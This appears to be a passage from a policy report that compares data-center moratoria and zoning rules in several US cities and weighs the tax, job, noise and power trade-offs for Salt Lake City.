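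Tulsa's council considered a one-year pause but settled on nine months after some members objected, the Tulsa Flyer (2026) reported. Planners had to update the council every 60 days, and the pause would end early if new zoning passed, according to Morgan's *Tulsa City Council votes to approve moratorium on data center construction*. Oklahoma City set the same final date and also allowed its pause to end early, according to OK Energy Today's *Data center moratorium in OKC* (2026). Regular progress reports would be useful in Salt Lake City, where the council needs to know by about February whether the draft is on schedule.

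Indianapolis chose a much longer pause than Salt Lake City, even though it already had proposed rules on sound, water management and electrical capacity. Mirror Indy (2026) reported that councilors voted 23–1 in August for a pause through the end of 2027 to have more time to refine those rules.

The reports on these pauses mostly describe plans for permanent rules, so they don't yet show which standards work best. Tucson has already adopted its rules. AZ Luminaria reported that the city council made large data centers a separate land use with their own standards, including the half-mile distance. Some residents thought the rules were too weak, and at the same meeting the council told staff to keep studying stricter rules or a complete ban. Salt Lake City's council may face the same pressure after it votes.

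A city can also write rules without a pause. The city council in Aurora, Colorado, rejected a six-month ban 6–5, with the mayor breaking the tie, and ordered development standards instead, according to Denver7's *Aurora City Council rejects six-month data center ban*. Going without a pause avoids stopping projects that might be acceptable, but it lets developers apply before the standards are ready.

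Hill County, Texas, replaced its short-lived pause with a development checklist. The developer that had sued for $100 million dropped the case in return for $100,000 in legal fees, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026). The law firm advises developers that the rules a government writes during a pause may matter more than the pause, because those rules will govern later projects.

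### The case for allowing data centers

A ban would cost Salt Lake City its share of the taxes on data centers, which could total $500,000 to $1.4 million a year for a 5 MW building. Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey argued that data centers could help replace lost tax revenue and make the city more affordable if they had little effect on water and energy supplies. A small closed-loop data center can meet that condition more easily than a very large one.

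Data centers also provide construction work. Julian Aguilar of the electrical workers' union IBEW Local 68 told Denver's council that the CoreSite project could mean "ten years of wages and benefits" for members. A campus that expands in stages can employ electricians for years, while a single building like Qlevr's would provide little more than a year of work.

The evidence on permanent jobs is weaker and consists mainly of forecasts. Qlevr's Indiana project is eventually expected to provide 20 jobs, or about seven per megawatt, compared with about 0.6 per megawatt in the Stratos plan. If these forecasts are right, a small data center employs more people per megawatt, but still very few in total. Speakers in Tulsa cited low long-term employment as one of their objections.

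A data center's net effect on jobs also depends on what it replaces. Provo-based Volition wants to put a data center in a million-square-foot warehouse in Spanish Fork, south of Provo. The warehouse still operates as a distribution center, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *As other local governments pass data center bans* (2026), so Spanish Fork could lose warehouse jobs while gaining data center jobs.

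Spanish Fork changed its rules to make the project possible. Its code didn't let facilities generate their own power, and in August the city council spent much of a six-hour meeting on requirements for data centers and other facilities that would do so (Nielson, 2026, *Data center discussion*). The council delayed its vote but approved a zoning change in September (Harkins, 2026, *Will a data center join the wind turbines at Spanish Fork Canyon*).

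Spanish Fork and Provo both accept some data centers but made opposite choices about on-site power. The Spanish Fork proposal included a cap of 500 MW, ten times Provo's limit and 100 times the upper estimate for Northpoint. With on-site generation, the grid might not have to supply a large new customer, but generators that burned fuel would expose people nearby to exhaust year-round.

Converting warehouses into data centers could also make sense in Northpoint, since it would reuse existing buildings and reduce truck traffic. Salt Lake City could allow conversions on sites far enough from homes and require closed-loop cooling. The noise limits would have to cover converted buildings too, since their cooling fans would be just as loud as those at new ones.
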